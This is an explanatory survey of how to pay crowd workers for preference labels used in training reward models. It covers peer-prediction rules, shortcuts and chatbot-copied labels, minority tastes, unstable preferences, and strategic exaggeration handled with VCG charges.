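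Cai and Li use the same imbalance to detect careless labeling. They study chatbot users who occasionally choose between two responses, and propose drawing one response from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. If careful people would choose the stronger model's response 70% of the time, a user who judges carefully only half the time and otherwise picks at random will choose it 60% of the time. The requester can estimate each user's care from how often they choose the stronger model, then discard the least careful users' labels. The method filters labels and doesn't pay for them. Paying users on this basis would give them a reason to choose whichever response looked like the stronger model's.

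Workers also may not agree on an order of quality. Suppose a third of them rank three responses X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds Y to Z, and two-thirds Z to X, which forms a cycle. Each worker's ranking is consistent, but honest workers lose 0.22 points a label on average under the bonus-penalty payment, because it treats the cycle as a sign of dishonesty. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) offers a statistical model for such data, but the model doesn't specify how to pay workers. Groups with opposed tastes cause problems even without a cycle, because a worker may be scored against two people from the other group.

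Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan based their 2025 model in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* on RLHF. It uses the same assumptions as reward modelling and lets workers choose both how hard to work and whether to be truthful. The main theories behind the other two payments for comparisons do not include effort. Manyika and colleagues proposed a framework called Acyclic Peer Agreement and set three goals for it, concerning uninformed equilibria, honest reporting and effort. They wrote that they hoped to prove it could meet all three, but no proof appears to have been published since.

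## Shared shortcuts and labels copied from AI systems

Paying workers based on how well their labels match rewards agreement, and workers can agree without reading carefully. For example, two workers who always choose the longer response will agree every time.

Suppose one model wrote both responses in every pair and the requester uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which pays for agreement on the same pair and subtracts agreement across different pairs. Two careful workers, who each pick the better response 80% of the time, agree on 68% of the pairs they share and on 50% of different pairs, so each earns 0.18 points a pair. Two workers who always choose the longer response pick the better one only 60% of the time, but each earns about 0.5 points a pair. They agree on every shared pair but on only about half of different pairs, because the form lists the longer response first about half the time.

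If a point is worth 40 cents and judging a pair carefully takes 4 cents' worth of effort, a worker's average gain per pair, in cents, is:

| | The other worker judges carefully | The other worker picks the longer response |
|---|---|---|
| **She judges carefully** | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| **She picks the longer response** | 2.4 | 20 |

Working carefully and choosing the longer response are both equilibria, but choosing by length pays about six times as much. The proof that no equilibrium pays more than honesty doesn't apply here, because it assumes that a worker learns only which response in each pair she judges better. Subtracting agreement across pairs doesn't remove the reward for choosing by length, because the position of the longer response changes from pair to pair, just as the position of the better one does.

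### Why the requester can't tell which signal it is buying

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this weakness is general. Its main example is students who grade each other's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes at a glance.

A payment rule that uses only the workers' reports can't distinguish reports about quality from reports about length. If workers' judgements of quality are related to each other in exactly the same way as their readings of some easy cue, such as length, the rule pays the same for both on average. Only judging quality takes effort, so all the workers are better off if they all report the cue. The proof covers any rule that works for three or more workers and doesn't require the requester to know in advance how their judgements are related. Correlated agreement and the robust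 truth serum are both such rules.

The theorem shows that such jobs exist, but not that all jobs are like this. Honesty still pays best if workers who judge carefully agree with each other so much more often than workers who use any easy shortcut that the extra pay covers the effort. But the requester can't control how often workers agree, and workers who check which response is longer all get the same answer.

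### Occasional checks and flat pay

Gao and colleagues' alternative compares workers with a trusted evaluator instead of with each other. The requester has the evaluator judge a random sample of the pairs. A worker's pay depends on her agreement with the evaluator on those pairs, and she gets a fixed amount for all the others, whatever she reports.

Suppose the evaluator in the length example is also right 80% of the time, and the requester scores the checked pairs with the same rule as before. A careful worker averages 0.18 points on a checked pair, and a worker who picks the longer response averages 0.06. If the requester checks 10% of the pairs, a point must be worth at least $3.33 for the difference to cover 4 cents of effort per pair. Careful work is then the best choice no matter what the other workers do.

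Paying workers for agreeing with each other on the unchecked pairs means the requester has to check more pairs, because the checks must now also outweigh what workers gain by using the shortcut together. If a point is worth $3.33 on every pair, honest work by everyone doesn't pay more than the shortcut until the requester checks about 75% of the pairs. Smaller peer payments lower this figure, but it reaches 10% only when they are zero. Gao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding peer payments never reduces the number of checks needed in any scheme of this kind that they knew of.

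This comparison is a little unfair to peer prediction because it requires honesty to pay more than any shortcut workers might coordinate on, and they may not coordinate on one. It also counts only the checks and ignores the cost of the payments, because the students in the main example earn marks, not money. In the length example, a worker can lose $3.33 on a checked pair, so to rule out negative pay the requester would have to add $3.33 for each checked pair, or about 33 cents per label overall.

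Finding a trusted evaluator is the more serious difficulty for preference labels, because on questions of taste an expert's verdict is only one more opinion. A requester without such an evaluator can still use knowledge of the shortcut. The theorem is about rules that treat all signals alike, but a requester can measure the length of a response and treat it differently. Suppose that, when subtracting agreement on different pairs, the requester uses only pairs in which the longer response is in the same position. Workers who choose by length then agree every time on both the same pair and different pairs, so they earn nothing. Two careful workers still earn 0.17 points, almost as much as before. This works only for shortcuts the requester has thought of, and the most obvious one today is to ask a chatbot.

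### How often workers use chatbots

The best-known estimate is from 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used a language model to summarize text. More recent figures vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025 and checked the written answers for pasted text and other signs of AI use. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. They flagged nobody in another group of 50 on Prolific whom they had asked not to use AI, but with so few people, the difference from 8% could be due to chance.

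The best evidence on how often crowd workers use AI comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly to records of 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT contributed to 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time. But 68% of the workers had used it for at least one submission, which helps explain why surveys of workers give much higher figures. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users described by Stanford's business school, nearly a third said they had used chatbots for some of their survey work.

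Several details are less reassuring for requesters who buy preference labels. About half the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, and 55% involved attitudes, preferences or other subjective responses. Workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks. They were paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had received a payment decision and whose instructions visibly prohibited AI. The 1% figure may also be too low, because Sehgal and colleagues couldn't see the use of other chatbots, which three-quarters of these workers used more than once a month. But people who use ChatGPT every week probably use it for work more than the average worker does, which would push the figure up.

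Most of these submissions were for research studies, and the evidence from AI training itself is anecdotal. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve rating ChatGPT's responses. One said people used AI "all the time" and often lost their jobs over it. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

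AI use is harder to detect when workers submit only a choice, because a preference label has no writing style and a worker can easily wait a minute before clicking. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects look for repetitive words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed AI use, most often from the writing style or unusually fast completion.

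Little is known about how pay affects workers' use of shared shortcuts or labels copied from AI systems. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) registered an experiment with about 3,000 participants that is due to run until the end of December 2026.

### Paying only for agreement the AI labels don't explain

The conditioned agreement score in Zhang and colleagues' *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* treats a chatbot's answer the way the earlier example treated length.

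1. The requester has an AI system label the pairs, or a sample of them.
2. The requester sorts the pairs into groups by the AI label. With two possible answers, one group contains the pairs on which the AI chose the first response and the other contains the rest.
3. For each pair a worker labelled, the requester picks another worker who labelled it too. She gains a point if they match on that pair, and loses a point if her label matches the other worker's label on a different pair from the same group.
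4. The requester averages her points within each group, then averages the groups according to their size.

If a form has more than two answer options, the requester uses correlated agreement's broader definition of a match and, for each group, works out which answers count as matching.

Suppose each response is equally likely to be better, careful workers are right 80% of the time, and a chatbot is right 75% of the time and always gives the same answer to the same question. In the group of pairs where the chatbot chose the first response, a careful worker also chooses the first response 65% of the time. Someone who copies the chatbot therefore matches the careful worker on 65% of shared pairs and 65% of different pairs in that group, so copying earns nothing.

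| Two workers compared | Ordinary agreement score | Conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 0.18 | 0.135 |
| One careful, one copying the chatbot | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both copying the chatbot | 0.50 | 0 |

### The assumptions, and which ones failed

Real chatbots sometimes give different answers to the same question. Suppose this one always gives the same answer on 80% of pairs and chooses at random on the other 20%. If two workers ask it separately, their labels match 90% of the time on the same pair and 82% of the time on different pairs in the same group, so each worker earns 0.08 points for copying. The requester's single AI label doesn't show whether the chatbot would repeat that answer, so it can't account for all of the agreement between the two copies.

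Zhang and colleagues' strongest guarantee assumes that this leftover agreement is close to zero. The requester's AI label has to explain nearly all of the connection between two workers' copied labels, and between a copied label and the right answer. If it does, no strategy can beat honesty by more than a small amount. This includes blending, in which a worker combines her own judgement with the chatbot's, for example by choosing the second response only if both prefer it.

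A weaker assumption is enough to deter simpler cheating, in which a worker answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. The assumption is that, after the requester accounts for the AI labels, two careful workers' labels are more closely related than either two copied labels or a copied label and a careful one.

Zhang and colleagues tested these assumptions with five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and small models from the Gemma, Mistral and Phi families) on three sets of toxicity labels and one set of preference labels. The strong assumptions failed. Copied labels remained related to each other even when the requester and the workers used the same model. The weaker assumption generally held if the requester used the same model as at least one of the workers being compared.

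The one exception was GPT-4 on the preference labels. When the requester and both workers used GPT-4, the remaining relationship between the workers' copied labels measured 0.256, compared with 0.225 between two human workers' labels. Workers would therefore score higher if everyone copied GPT-4 than if everyone worked honestly.

### Results on the preference data

The preference dataset contains 10,461 comparisons between responses from two different models. Two ordinary workers and two experts, all from Prolific, rated each comparison on a five-point scale. Nobody knows which of them cheated, if any, so Zhang and colleagues treated the original labels as honest and replaced some workers with simulated cheaters. These cheaters copied an AI system, answered at random, or gave the most common answer nine times out of ten, and each kind made up at most 20% of the workers.

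The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real worker scores higher than a randomly chosen cheater. AUC ranges from 0.5 for a useless score to 1 for a perfect one. When the cheaters copied GPT-4, the conditioned score had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for ordinary correlated agreement and 0.65 for simple matching. It was also much steadier across trials. In the worst tenth, its AUC was 0.77 or lower, while that of ordinary correlated agreement was 0.43 or lower, which is worse than guessing.

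This success is consistent with the failure of the weaker assumption for GPT-4. That failure concerns workers who copy and are scored against others who copy, and at most a fifth of the simulated crowd copied. The result shows that the score can detect a minority of copiers, but not that honesty would pay best if copying became common.

For the other four models, the conditioned score's AUC was between 0.91 and 0.93. An older method, expectation-maximization, did as well or better, at 0.92 to 0.97. It estimates the right answers and each worker's error rates together from all the labels, without using any AI labels. Zhang and colleagues explain that older methods can catch copiers when they are rare or use different models, because their answers then stand out from everyone else's. The conditioned score is most useful when many workers copy the same good model.

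Requesters may not know which model cheaters used. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest, which worked well in a test where cheaters chose between two models. The AI labels cost very little, and in most tests generating them for half of the questions was enough.

An AUC of 0.85 still means a cheater outscores a real worker 15% of the time, so it would be unfair to dismiss someone on this score alone. No one was paid based on the score, so the experiment doesn't show whether such payments would discourage copying.

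### When AI labels closely match human ones

The models in these tests are now very old, and today's models may predict human preferences much better. In the two-response example, the conditioned score for honest work falls as the chatbot improves. It is 0.135 points when the chatbot is right 75% of the time, 0.034 when it is right 95% of the time, and zero when it is always right. At 95%, each point must be worth $1.17 to cover 4 cents of effort.

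Recent studies find that AI and human labels can be hard to tell apart. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares labels on texts from 14 published papers. Agreement between language models and human coders closely tracked agreement among the coders, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), replacing some people's ratings with a model's hardly changed overall agreement on films but reduced it on political claims.

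The conditioned score could still work despite these findings. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the workers'. It then agrees with a careful worker 68% of the time, as often as another careful worker does, and honest work still earns 0.115 points. The score has problems when the chatbot agrees with workers more often than they agree with each other. At 95% accuracy, it would agree with each worker 77% of the time.

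There are signs of this even in the old data, where GPT-4's labels were more closely related to a human's than two experts' labels were to each other. After conditioning on a second set of GPT-4 labels, the two experts' labels were more closely related. No published test appears to have repeated this comparison with current models.

If an AI system predicts everything that careful workers agree on, the requester could buy its labels and skip the workers. But the requester needs some honest human labels to find out whether it does, and if it does, the conditioned score would give workers almost no reason to provide them. The requester could instead have a small group label a sample under supervision, without access to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, whatever agreement remains between people may come from shared mistakes, which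 the score would reward.

### Deliberate collusion

Conditioning on AI labels doesn't remove other shortcuts. If the chatbot chooses the longer response 60% of the time, two workers who always choose the longer one still earn 0.48 points under the conditioned score. The requester can group pairs by both length and AI label, but each extra cue leaves fewer pairs in each group.

Colluding workers can also invent a rule, such as choosing the response whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. The requester can't anticipate every rule, but can make collusion less profitable by comparing each worker with others chosen at random from a large pool. Under the ordinary agreement score, with points worth 40 cents, colluders who use the alphabet rule earn less than careful workers if they make up less than about 12% of the pool, and more if their share is larger.

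Some groups may be larger than this. In Xu and Malkin's first Mechanical Turk sample, 41% of participants had related IP addresses, which could mean that people were working together or that one person had several accounts. A requester can at least avoid scoring accounts with related IP addresses against one another.

Checking each worker's record over many jobs should also help, because a few people do most of the copying. In the Prolific data, 5% of workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions, and excluding them cut the share of such submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A requester could include some pairs where the better option is nearly certain but a popular chatbot picks the other one, and track each worker's results on them across jobs.

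## Minority views and answers with no preference behind them

A worker who doesn't skim, copy or collude can still disagree with everyone else, because she has unusual taste or has no preference between the two options. In either case, a scheme that rewards agreement pays her as if she had been careless.

### When one group's taste is the reverse of another's

Suppose every pair in a batch contains a blunt answer and a gentle one, and 70% of workers always prefer the gentle answer while 30% always prefer the blunt one. A worker gains a point if her label matches that of a randomly chosen peer and loses a point if it doesn't. An honest worker who prefers blunt answers matches 30% of the time, so she averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points a pair. If she reverses all her labels, she averages +0.4, the same as an honest worker in the majority. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, she averages −0.2 with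 honest labels and +0.2 with reversed ones, provided the form lists the blunt answer first half the time.

A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on honest labels from everyone would learn a reward gap of about 0.85 in favour of the gentle answers. If the whole minority reverses its labels, the requester sees unanimous choices, and training pushes the gap as high as it can go.

A worker gains by reversing her answers only if she knows she is in the minority. If she doesn't know which group she is in, she has a 70% chance of averaging +0.4 points per pair and a 30% chance of averaging −0.4, so honesty earns her an expected 0.16 points per pair. But she can soon work out her group from her pay, because an honest minority worker has less than a 2% chance of a positive total over 20 pairs. The requester can withhold the scores until the job ends, but workers will remember them on the next job.

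Double or nothing with a human reference has the same problem. The truth serum can pay a minority well, but it needs many workers on each pair. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) reports that Radanovic and Faltings proved in 2015 that no payment based only on labels can make honesty strictly best for a mixed crowd unless the requester knows how different workers' judgements are distributed. The requester can overcome this limit by having each worker label many pairs and estimating those distributions from the labels.

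### Learning the groups from the labels

Agarwal and colleagues extend correlated agreement, which counts two reports as a match if workers give that pair of reports more often on the same question than on different questions. They determine which reports match separately for each pair of worker groups. If workers who like blunt answers reliably choose the opposite of workers who like gentle ones, opposite labels count as a match between the two groups.

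Suppose each worker's label reflects her group's taste 80% of the time. Two workers from the same group then agree on 68% of shared pairs, and two from opposed groups disagree on 68%, compared with 50% by chance. An honest worker therefore earns 0.18 points whichever group her peer comes from, whereas under the ordinary rule an honest minority worker would lose about 0.07.

The requester could instead compare workers only with others from their own group, but often there wouldn't be anyone to compare them with. If three people label each pair, a minority worker has only a 51% chance that at least one of the other two shares her taste.

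Agarwal and colleagues group workers by comparing how their labels relate to a third person's. Two workers who agree and disagree with that person in much the same way go into the same group. Grouping takes far less data than studying every pair of workers. A crowd of 200 contains 19,900 pairs, but two groups require only three tables, one within each group and one between them.

The scheme still needs workers to label many of the same pairs. In the example, a requester who compares two workers on 50 shared pairs will misjudge whether they have the same taste less than 1% of the time. If all 200 workers label the same 50 pairs, that takes 10,000 labels and covers only 50 pairs. Agarwal and colleagues suggest having two reference workers label a large pool and everyone else label a sample of it. With a pool of 1,000 pairs, each pair would still get about ten labels.

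Workers within a group also differ, which limits the guarantee. No strategy can beat honesty by more than the sum of two errors, one from treating a group's members as alike and the other from estimating the tables. More data reduces the estimation error, but reducing the grouping error takes more groups, and therefore more tables to estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated the first error on eight existing datasets, with tasks such as identifying ducks and judging search results. With 15% as many groups as workers, an average worker could gain less than 20% of her expected pay by misreporting. They assumed the tables contained no estimation error. The datasets came with answer keys, and nobody received these payments, so the test provides little evidence about crowds with opposed tastes.

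Even a perfect grouping gives a minority worker no strict reason to be honest. If she reverses every label, the requester puts her in the majority group and she earns the same 0.18 points as she would for honest answers. This is better than rewarding her for lying, but a worker who has already learned to answer like the majority has no reason to stop.

The theory also assumes that the questions are alike before anyone answers them. Suppose the two groups agree on 80% of the pairs, which concern pets and cooking, and take opposite sides on the other 20%, which concern politics. Their labels agree most of the time, so the scheme counts identical labels as a match on every pair. On the political pairs, minority workers can again gain by reversing their labels. The requester would have to learn separate tables for politics from the labels on those pairs alone.

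Grouping people by age or politics instead of by their labels would require less data, and Agarwal and colleagues raise it as a possibility. However, such traits may predict people's preferences poorly. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Prolific workers used their own values to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how much traits could explain. Still, grouping these workers by their profiles would have put many people with different judgements together.

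### Comparing workers with themselves or their group

Liu and colleagues prefer repeated questions, which easily avoid the problem of opposed tastes because each worker's answers are compared only with her own. But a worker who consistently reverses her labels also gets a full score.

A requester could also choose near-certain questions for each group, using pairs on which almost all of that group's careful members would agree. Finding these pairs with a reward model requires a separate model for each group. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes ways to train such models for groups or for individuals. Each model fits its group's taste better but has fewer labels to learn from. If 30% of a 10,000-label dataset comes from the minority, the minority's model has only 3,000. Park and colleagues ease this shortage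 by having the models share a description of the responses' features, learned from everybody's data, so that each model has to learn only how its group weighs those features.

The requester also has to know a worker's group before testing her. If asked, she has an incentive to name whichever group has the easier questions. The requester could instead infer her group from her labels, but only from labels she gave before she could earn a reward from the test.

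### Asking about a written standard

The requester can sometimes remove taste from the question. For example, the requester could ask which response about assisted dying more fairly presents the main arguments on both sides, rather than which response is better. People who disagree about assisted dying could still give the same answer, so it becomes reasonable again to compare a worker's answer with a random peer's.

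When workers judge responses against a written standard, their labels show which response meets the standard, not which one people prefer. Whoever wrote the standard has already decided which values apply. A company may want that for its safety rules, but it defeats the purpose of a survey of public opinion.

Workers can also interpret the rating criteria differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks miss this, because a worker can apply an unintended interpretation the same way every time. Group-based payment would miss it too, because it can't distinguish a group that interprets the criteria differently from one that has different preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend concrete rubrics with examples, and separate questions about qualities such as accuracy and completeness. For high-stakes datasets, they also suggest interviewing 10 to 20 workers about how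 they understood the criteria.

### Answers from people with no preference

All these remedies assume that each worker has a judgement to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that many labels have no settled judgement behind them. Converse found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. Later work, including Slovic's in 1995, found that people often build a preference when asked for one, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate".

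Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' answers into four types and illustrate them with PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. In 44 cases, the same person scored an identical reply to the same prompt more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Type of answer | Example from PRISM | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Leave it out or give it less weight |
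| Constructed preference: the person builds one on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact: the person misreads the reply or the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the form or screen the workers |
| Genuine preference, though not yet firm | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

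These counts can't show how common each type is, because the researchers started from inconsistent scores and classified only 44 of them. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, other small talk or factual questions, largely because the researchers used the label when they couldn't think of a plausible reason to prefer one score over another. So the data contain no clear examples of non-attitudes about values, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most.

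### Repeated and reworded items

To estimate how often people contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar items that the same person had scored, and counted a gap of at least 15 points between the scores as inconsistent. They found inconsistency in 136 of 683 pairs (20%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold found inconsistency in 55% of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, so the PRISM rate evidently depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include.

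Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers looked at seven pairs of similar prompts, three of which they considered equivalent apart from wording. For those three, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

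Some of these differences may reflect real distinctions. On average, people rated the version of the reactor request that mentioned "ignoring alarms" about 15 points more harmful than the other, a gap that random answers wouldn't produce. The phrase may have sounded more reckless. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In 8% of cases, the rater put them in the opposite order by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version. Such a reversal is harder to explain as a matter of taste, though the rater could have misread the scale.

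### How many majority labels change

Ghafouri and colleagues say that filtering out highly inconsistent workers flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, but their appendix supports a smaller figure. They repeatedly drew five workers and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. The result changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half of the workers, and for 11 (7.3%) when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, so filtering out the less consistent half probably changed only 11.3% of the labels.

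Their measure of inconsistency for this test is also questionable. It compares how much a worker's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across randomly chosen prompts, and it doesn't use repeated or reworded items. Suppose one worker rates four self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60 and 80 according to how dangerous they are, while another rates all four 80. If their other ratings are similar, the first worker looks less consistent, even though she may have read more carefully.

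The workers with more consistent scores rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. This may be partly because someone who treats everything about a serious theme as harmful will get both a low inconsistency score and a high average. Majority labels are also unusually easy to flip on these prompts because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline cases, with 64% of the prompts from the middle three of eleven harm levels.

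None of this shows that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering would improve a reward model remains an open question.

### Objections to the study

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to two objections. The first is that a better statistical model could handle the inconsistency, for example by estimating each worker's error rate. They reply, convincingly, that an answer with no preference behind it needs different treatment from an answer that depends on wording. The second objection is that errors will average out over enough labels. They reply that errors in one direction don't average out, but their main evidence that the errors go in one direction is that less consistent workers saw less harm, which relies on the questionable measure.

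They also doubt that inattention explains everything, because people who passed attention checks still contradicted themselves, and the contradictions varied with wording and content. Inattention is still a plausible explanation for many of the PRISM cases. Someone who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100 may have no opinion about greetings, or may have been clicking without looking.

Inconsistency scores varied smoothly from person to person, so if the cause is inattention, it isn't limited to an obvious group of bad workers. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation, so a requester can't avoid the problem by selecting workers on those traits. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how common these answers are in ordinary preference data or how much they affect trained models.

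### How pay can create opinions

Suppose a requester pays a worker 10 cents each time she sees a pair of responses again and repeats her earlier choice. If she has no preference between the two and answers afresh, she matches her earlier choice half the time and earns 5 cents on average. She can earn the full 10 cents by keeping a note of her first answer, or by following a rule such as always choosing the more formal response, even though she has no such preference.

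Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time as one sign of a genuine preference, but a stable answer is much weaker evidence of one when the worker gets a bonus for stability.

Rewards for agreement also tempt workers to coordinate on something, such as a visible cue, when they have no preference. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, two such workers earn nothing on average if they choose at random, so they can gain only by making their answers match.

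A requester can avoid some of this by repeating contested pairs without tying pay to the results. If many workers change their answers on the same pair, the problem is probably in the pair or the instructions. If one worker changes her answers far more often than others do on the same pairs, the requester can look more closely at her work. The requester can then base pay on questions with near-certain answers, though a worker who makes an effort only on easy pairs will still pass.

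Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend an "unsure" option that carries no penalty. A requester who pays a consistency bonus would have to count "unsure" followed by "unsure" as a match. Otherwise, the worker would still do better to invent an opinion.

### The case for keeping unstable answers

A choice that someone makes up on the spot can still be useful. Suppose a worker would choose response A over response B 75% of the time. She has a weak preference for A, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such answers can be defensible. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this kind of variation. A 75% chance of choosing A corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.1, and a reward model would learn that gap from the labels of many similar workers, even if each of them often changed her mind.

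Paying for consistency does little harm here if each worker remembers her first answer, because 75% of the first answers still favour A, though the repeated labels add no information. But if workers choose by a rule that is easy to remember, the first answers change too.

Answers with no preference behind them do limited damage if they are random. Suppose 70% of workers have a preference, and 80% of those prefer A. If the other 30% choose at random, A gets 71% of the labels and the reward gap between A and B falls from 1.39 to 0.90, so A still scores higher. If those workers instead all choose the longer response, and that is B, A gets 56% and the gap falls to 0.24.

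The 75% figure is also useful only if the worker is swayed by things the requester wants the model to learn. Her answers reflect a real conflict between two good qualities if she chooses A when she is thinking about accuracy and B when she is thinking about kindness, but they reflect only the layout if she chooses whichever response the form lists first. Randomizing the order keeps this habit from favouring either response, but randomization can't correct for a preference for longer or more formal answers.

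## Workers who want to influence the trained model

The payment schemes so far are designed for workers who want money and would rather avoid effort. Some workers may also care what the model will say. For example, a careful worker who thinks chatbots are too quick to refuse medical questions might exaggerate her preferences to move the model further.

### Why averaging rewards exaggeration

Suppose three workers rate how blunt a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and the requester trains it to match the average. Their honest ratings are 3, 5 and 6, which average 4.7. If the third worker reports 10 instead, the average becomes 6, which is what she wants. The first worker can respond by reporting 0, which lowers the average to 5. Nobody can now gain by changing their rating, but the requester sees ratings of 0, 5 and 10 even though the workers nearly agree.

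Using the median removes this incentive. The median of the honest ratings is 5, and it stays there if the third worker reports 10. She can move it only by reporting a number below 5, which moves it further from the 6 she wants. If a worker wants the result to be close to her own rating, reporting honestly is best for her whatever the others report.

Because a reward model pools many choices, a worker can exaggerate her preferences across comparisons, even though picking her favourite is the most she can do in any one. For example, if she would honestly choose the blunt answer 60% of the time, she can choose it every time. She can also lie about one comparison to affect another, because standard reward learning behaves like a voting rule called the Borda count. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits the Borda count result to Siththaranjan and colleagues.

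Under a Borda count, an option's score depends on how often it beats the others. Suppose five workers each compare responses X, Y and Z in pairs. Three prefer Y to X, two prefer X to Y, and everyone puts Z last. Y wins 8 comparisons and X wins 7, so the reward model scores Y highest. If the two who prefer X also claim that Z is better than Y, Y wins only 6 and X scores highest, although three of the five workers still rank Y above X.

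### Charging workers for their influence

Economists have a standard remedy, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges each person for the harm her report does to everyone else. Park and colleagues apply it to workers who report a percentage for each response instead of picking one. The requester chooses the result that minimizes the total distance *d* from all the reports, and worker *i* pays

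$$\text{charge}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, \text{result}) - \min_{p} \sum_{j \neq i} d(P_j, p)$$

where *Pⱼ* is worker *j*'s report. The first sum is how far the others are from the actual result, and the second is how far they would have been from the best result without her.

For example, suppose *d* is the squared distance, so the result is the average of the bluntness ratings, and each unit of squared distance is worth 10 cents to a worker. Without the third worker, the average would be 4.

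| Third worker's report | Result | Her loss from the result | Charge | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (honest) | 4.7 | 18¢ | 9¢ | 27¢ |
| 10 | 6 | 0¢ | 80¢ | 80¢ |

No other report costs her less than the honest one.

Park and colleagues give an example of how much damage the charge might prevent. One worker believes the first of two responses deserves 60%, and everyone else believes it deserves 20%. The requester combines the reports by taking the lowest percentage anyone gave each response, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If everyone reports honestly, the first response gets 33%. If the first worker reports 87% instead, it gets 60%, her true opinion, no matter how many people disagree with her.

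Charging workers is difficult because they expect the requester to pay them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that an AI company could use negative payments. A requester could also pay a fixed fee and subtract the charge from it. With three raters, the fee would have to be $2.22 a rating to guarantee that nobody owed money. With 1,000 raters, it would be about a cent because each rater has little influence, but few requesters want 1,000 ratings of the same thing.

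The rule also has to assume the right dollar value for how much workers care about the model. If the third worker cares ten times as much as the formula assumes, she does best to report 9 and pay 56 cents. If she doesn't care about the model at all, she does best to report 4, her guess at the others' average, which reduces her charge to zero. So VCG, like some other schemes, rewards workers who only want money for predicting other people's answers.

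Charging makes more sense when the people reporting their preferences are customers. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals, that share the cost of one customized model. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members, and the provider trains the language model to maximize the groups' total reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Without charges, a group can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite response, provided it values some responses more than others and gives every response some value.

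Sun and colleagues extend the VCG charge to this setting. The provider has to know what model the others would have received without each group, which takes one extra training run per group, so a crowd of 500 workers would require 500 extra runs. The provider can instead compare the final model with versions saved during training, which requires no extra training, but then honesty is no longer guaranteed to be the best strategy. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider sometimes has to pay a group instead of charging it.

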